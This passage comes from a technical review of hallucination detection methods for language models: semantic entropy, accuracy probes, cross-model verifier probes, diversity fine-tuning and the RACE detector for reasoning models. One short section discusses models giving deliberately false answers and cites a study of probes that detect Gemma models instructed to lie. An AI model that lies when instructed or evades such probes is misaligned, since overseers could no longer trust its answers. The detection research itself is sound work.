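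Accuracy probes also do worse on these errors, which the definition can't explain because the probes don't use the samples. The average fall was 0.10 for probes tested on familiar questions and 0.14 for those tested on the other set. One possible reason is that the probes rely partly on signs of uncertainty that Kossen and colleagues found in the hidden states, and those signs are weak or missing when the model repeats an error. The probes must also use other information, because 0.81 is still far above chance. An ordinary accuracy probe is therefore a much better choice than semantic entropy for detecting self-consistent errors, if a developer has graded answers to train it on.

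### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models make some confident errors even though they have learned the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about two-thirds of the questions and wrong all six times on about 30 percent. On both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they were right on some tries and wrong on others for fewer than 6 percent of the questions.

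They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and changed the text around them. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some gave it a persona, some included typing errors, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. With these changes, the models got 4 to 6 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 7 to 14 percent of the Natural Questions ones wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

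To check that the models had learned these answers, Simhi and colleagues added a vector that shifts the models' internal activations towards those typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this fixed 13 to 21 percent of the new errors but only 5 to 7 percent of the errors on questions that a model had always got wrong.

Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), an earlier paper on the same problem, gives examples of wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy. Sampling several answers to the same prompt will not reveal such errors. Rewording the question could, because the model gives the right answer under another prompt. But Simhi and colleagues also found that the high-certainty errors persisted across prompts more than other errors did, so rewording probably helps least with the errors that semantic entropy misses.

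They call such errors "dishonest", following earlier work that distinguishes false answers from answers that conflict with the model's internal knowledge. The word doesn't imply intent to mislead. A model saying "Arctic fox" after a small change to its prompt is not evidence of deception in the ordinary sense.

Semantic entropy is not much use for detecting deception. A model that is trying to mislead may give the same false answer in every sample, which would score zero, or invent a new one each time, which would score high. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model is being honest.

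There is also some evidence that deception and uncertainty are separate signals inside a model. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to recognise when Gemma 3 models had been told to lie. Removing the effect of the entropy of the model's token predictions lowered the probes' AUROC by at most 0.004. This is only indirect evidence about semantic entropy, because the study tested lies told on instruction and measured entropy over tokens rather than meanings.

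### Checking with a second model

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues counted how often another model made the same self-consistent error as Qwen2.5-7B on the same question.

| Second model | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

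The overlap never exceeds 28.7 percent. Simhi and colleagues similarly found an overlap of 9 to 16 percent among errors on questions that two models could both answer. But these figures probably understate how often two models share a mistake. Tan and colleagues count a match only if the second model also gives the wrong answer in every sample, so a model that says "aluminium" in 14 of 15 samples doesn't count.

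Their remedy is a cross-model probe. They train one probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer and another on the hidden states of a second model, the verifier, as it reads the question and the finished answer. The error score combines the two:

score = (1 − λ) × *s*(writer) + λ × *s*(verifier)

Here *s* is the output of each probe, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on validation data. If the writer's probe gives "aluminium" an error score of 0.3, the verifier's probe gives it 0.8, and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.55. The verifier only has to read the answer once, without generating any text.

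Averaged over the same eight combinations, the cross-model probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets. The gains ranged from 0.015 to 0.10. The cross-model probe also detected inconsistent errors slightly better in 15 of the 16 tests. Self-consistent errors were still harder to detect with the cross-model probe than inconsistent errors were with a single probe.

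The gains depended heavily on the verifier. With Qwen2.5-7B as the writer, a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by only 0.005 to 0.02, while Llama-3.1-70B raised it by 0.05 on SciQ and 0.08 on TriviaQA. Verifiers from a different model family than the writer did better than verifiers of similar size from the same family. Setting λ to 0.5 without tuning still gave clear gains.

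The largest gains came from a verifier ten times the size of the model that wrote the answers, and anyone who can run such a verifier could have it answer the questions instead. The cross-model probe makes more sense when most questions are easy for the small model, because reading a short answer takes the large model much less computation than writing one. Like any accuracy probe, it also needs graded answers for training.

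People without access to hidden states can sample answers from a second model and compare them with the first model's. Tan and colleagues describe earlier methods of this kind as needing 10 to 20 extra answers per question. The low overlap between different models' self-consistent errors suggests that the comparison would expose most of them. It would also cause false alarms whenever the second model is wrong and the first is right, so the second model should be at least as accurate as the first.

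### Training the model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to express answers in more varied ways, hoping that wrong answers would then vary in meaning as well. Both methods start from the right answer to a question and a set of paraphrases that a language model generates. A language model also checks that all the paraphrases mean the same thing, and the program discards the whole set if they don't.

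The first method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce each paraphrase as an answer to the same question. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one output over another, in this case a list of several differently worded answers over a list of nearly identical ones. Li, Dai and Li also applied the two methods in sequence.

After training, they drew nine answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8 and computed discrete semantic entropy. The table averages their results over the three models. The last column shows how many TriviaQA questions the models got right.

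| Training | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, SQuAD | AUROC, NQ-Open | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 58% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 58% |

The two methods together raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over the original models. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of that, so training for variety adds closer to 0.025.

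With a threshold set to pass 80 percent of right answers, fine-tuning on paraphrases cut the share of wrong answers that also passed from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on NQ-Open and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD.

For Mistral on SQuAD, fine-tuning on paraphrases made almost no difference (0.710 compared with 0.708), DPO lowered the score to 0.698, and ordinary fine-tuning did better than either, at 0.749. For LLaMA on NQ-Open, fine-tuning on paraphrases did worse than ordinary fine-tuning (0.711 compared with 0.745). Li, Dai and Li attribute the weak results on NQ-Open to questions with several right answers. When asked why South Carolina seceded, for example, LLaMA sometimes answered slavery and sometimes states' rights, which raised the entropy of an answer they graded as correct.

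Supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 8.5 percentage points for LLaMA and 7 for Qwen, although Li, Dai and Li describe accuracy as generally stable. DPO alone left accuracy almost unchanged on all three question sets and raised AUROC by 0.03 on average, which makes it the better choice for a system that has to both answer questions and flag wrong answers.

In one of their examples, the original model makes a self-consistent error. Asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, it said orange in all nine samples, but they wore white. After the training, the nine samples included silver and blue, black and gold, deep blue, and crimson and gold. This raises the entropy from zero to about 1.7, so a system would now flag the answer. But the new answers are no more accurate, and they no longer mention orange, which is one of the team's colours. The model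 seems to have become less likely to give its best guess.

Raising the sampling temperature alone did not work as well as fine-tuning. At a temperature of 1.0, the best fine-tuned version beat the original model in all nine combinations of model and question set, by margins of 0.002 to 0.164. Picking the best version for each combination after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage somewhat.

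A developer who wants to keep the original model's accuracy could use the fine-tuned copy only to compute the score. Li, Dai and Li tested this and report that the signal transfers consistently, but the copy's score did worse than the original model's own semantic entropy in five of nine combinations, including all three for LLaMA. It did better in all three for Qwen.

Training for varied wording is also unlikely to fix errors that the model has learned firmly. A model that has learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal can say so in nine different ways, and a good judge will put all nine in one cluster. The training seems more likely to help when the model only weakly prefers an answer but low-variety sampling makes the preference look firm. Li, Dai and Li don't report how many of the errors that were identical in all ten runs became varied after training, so it isn't clear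 how many errors are of each kind.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Semantic entropy normally compares only the final answers, which can agree even when the steps conflict.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Asked where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters, the model said New York in three of four outputs. It reached that answer through the brokerage Smith Barney in one output, a company called "Smith & Nance" in another, and the advertising agency Ogilvy in the third. The fourth output named "Smithson's Insurance" in Washington, D.C. The model was clearly guessing, but because three outputs agree on New York, the discrete semantic entropy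 is only 0.56. Four answers naming four different companies would have scored 1.39.

Their detector, RACE, adds up four measures:

1. How often the steps in the sampled chains contradict the steps in the main one.
2. How much the final answers vary. For this they use SINdex, a version of semantic entropy that groups answers by their embeddings and gives less weight to loosely matched clusters.
3. How well the main chain predicts the sampled answers.
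4. How many of the names and other entities in the original reasoning are missing from a shortened version of it, which indicates how much the model speculated along the way.

The first measure looks for contradictions, so two compatible ways of reaching an answer shouldn't raise the score. A smaller model first shortens each reasoning chain to the steps that matter, since the raw chains contain many abandoned ideas. Without this step, RACE lost most of its advantage over SINdex.

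The table shows AUROC with five samples per question, averaged over six reasoning models. (Wang and colleagues tested RACE on a seventh, DeepSeek-R1, but couldn't obtain the token probabilities they needed to compute semantic entropy for it.)

| Question set | Semantic entropy | SINdex, answers only | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
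| SQuAD | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Semantic entropy performs close to chance on two of the four sets, but only a small part of this is because it does not use the reasoning. SINdex does not use the reasoning either, and it scores within 0.03 to 0.05 of RACE. Most of the gap must come from how the two methods handle the answers.

A likely reason is that reasoning models give longer final answers, which the two-way entailment test tends to put in separate clusters. Wang and colleagues adjusted SINdex's matching cut-off for long outputs but mention no similar change for semantic entropy. The token probabilities may also mislead, because the model's reasoning has usually settled the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. The discrete version of semantic entropy avoids this problem.

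Althoubi's results support counting answers. He tested eight open models, four of them with reasoning, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For each question, he sampled eight answers, grouped them by exact matching and computed the entropy, which had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model. Such answers are short and easy to group, so these results give little evidence of how well the method works on full-sentence answers.

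He also measured how reasoning affects the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Semantic entropy can't detect wrong answers that match. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, so any difference must come from the reasoning. He tested models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five question sets, and the chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one.

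Reasoning also makes wrong answers less common. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. The net effect on detection was small. With the 8-billion-parameter model, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without it on the competition problems, and 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without it on the other four sets. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer errors, but the samples agree on a larger share of them.

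Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers can help with those errors only when the chains contradict each other. A model that has learned a false fact can state it the same way in every chain, and RACE would miss the error. Wang and colleagues did not report separate results for questions on which all the final answers agreed, so their test doesn't show how many self-consistent errors the method catches. RACE adds a modest amount of time. On one graphics processor, generating five samples in a batch with the main answer took about 40 percent longer than generating the main answer alone, and RACE's own calculations raised that to about 49 percent.
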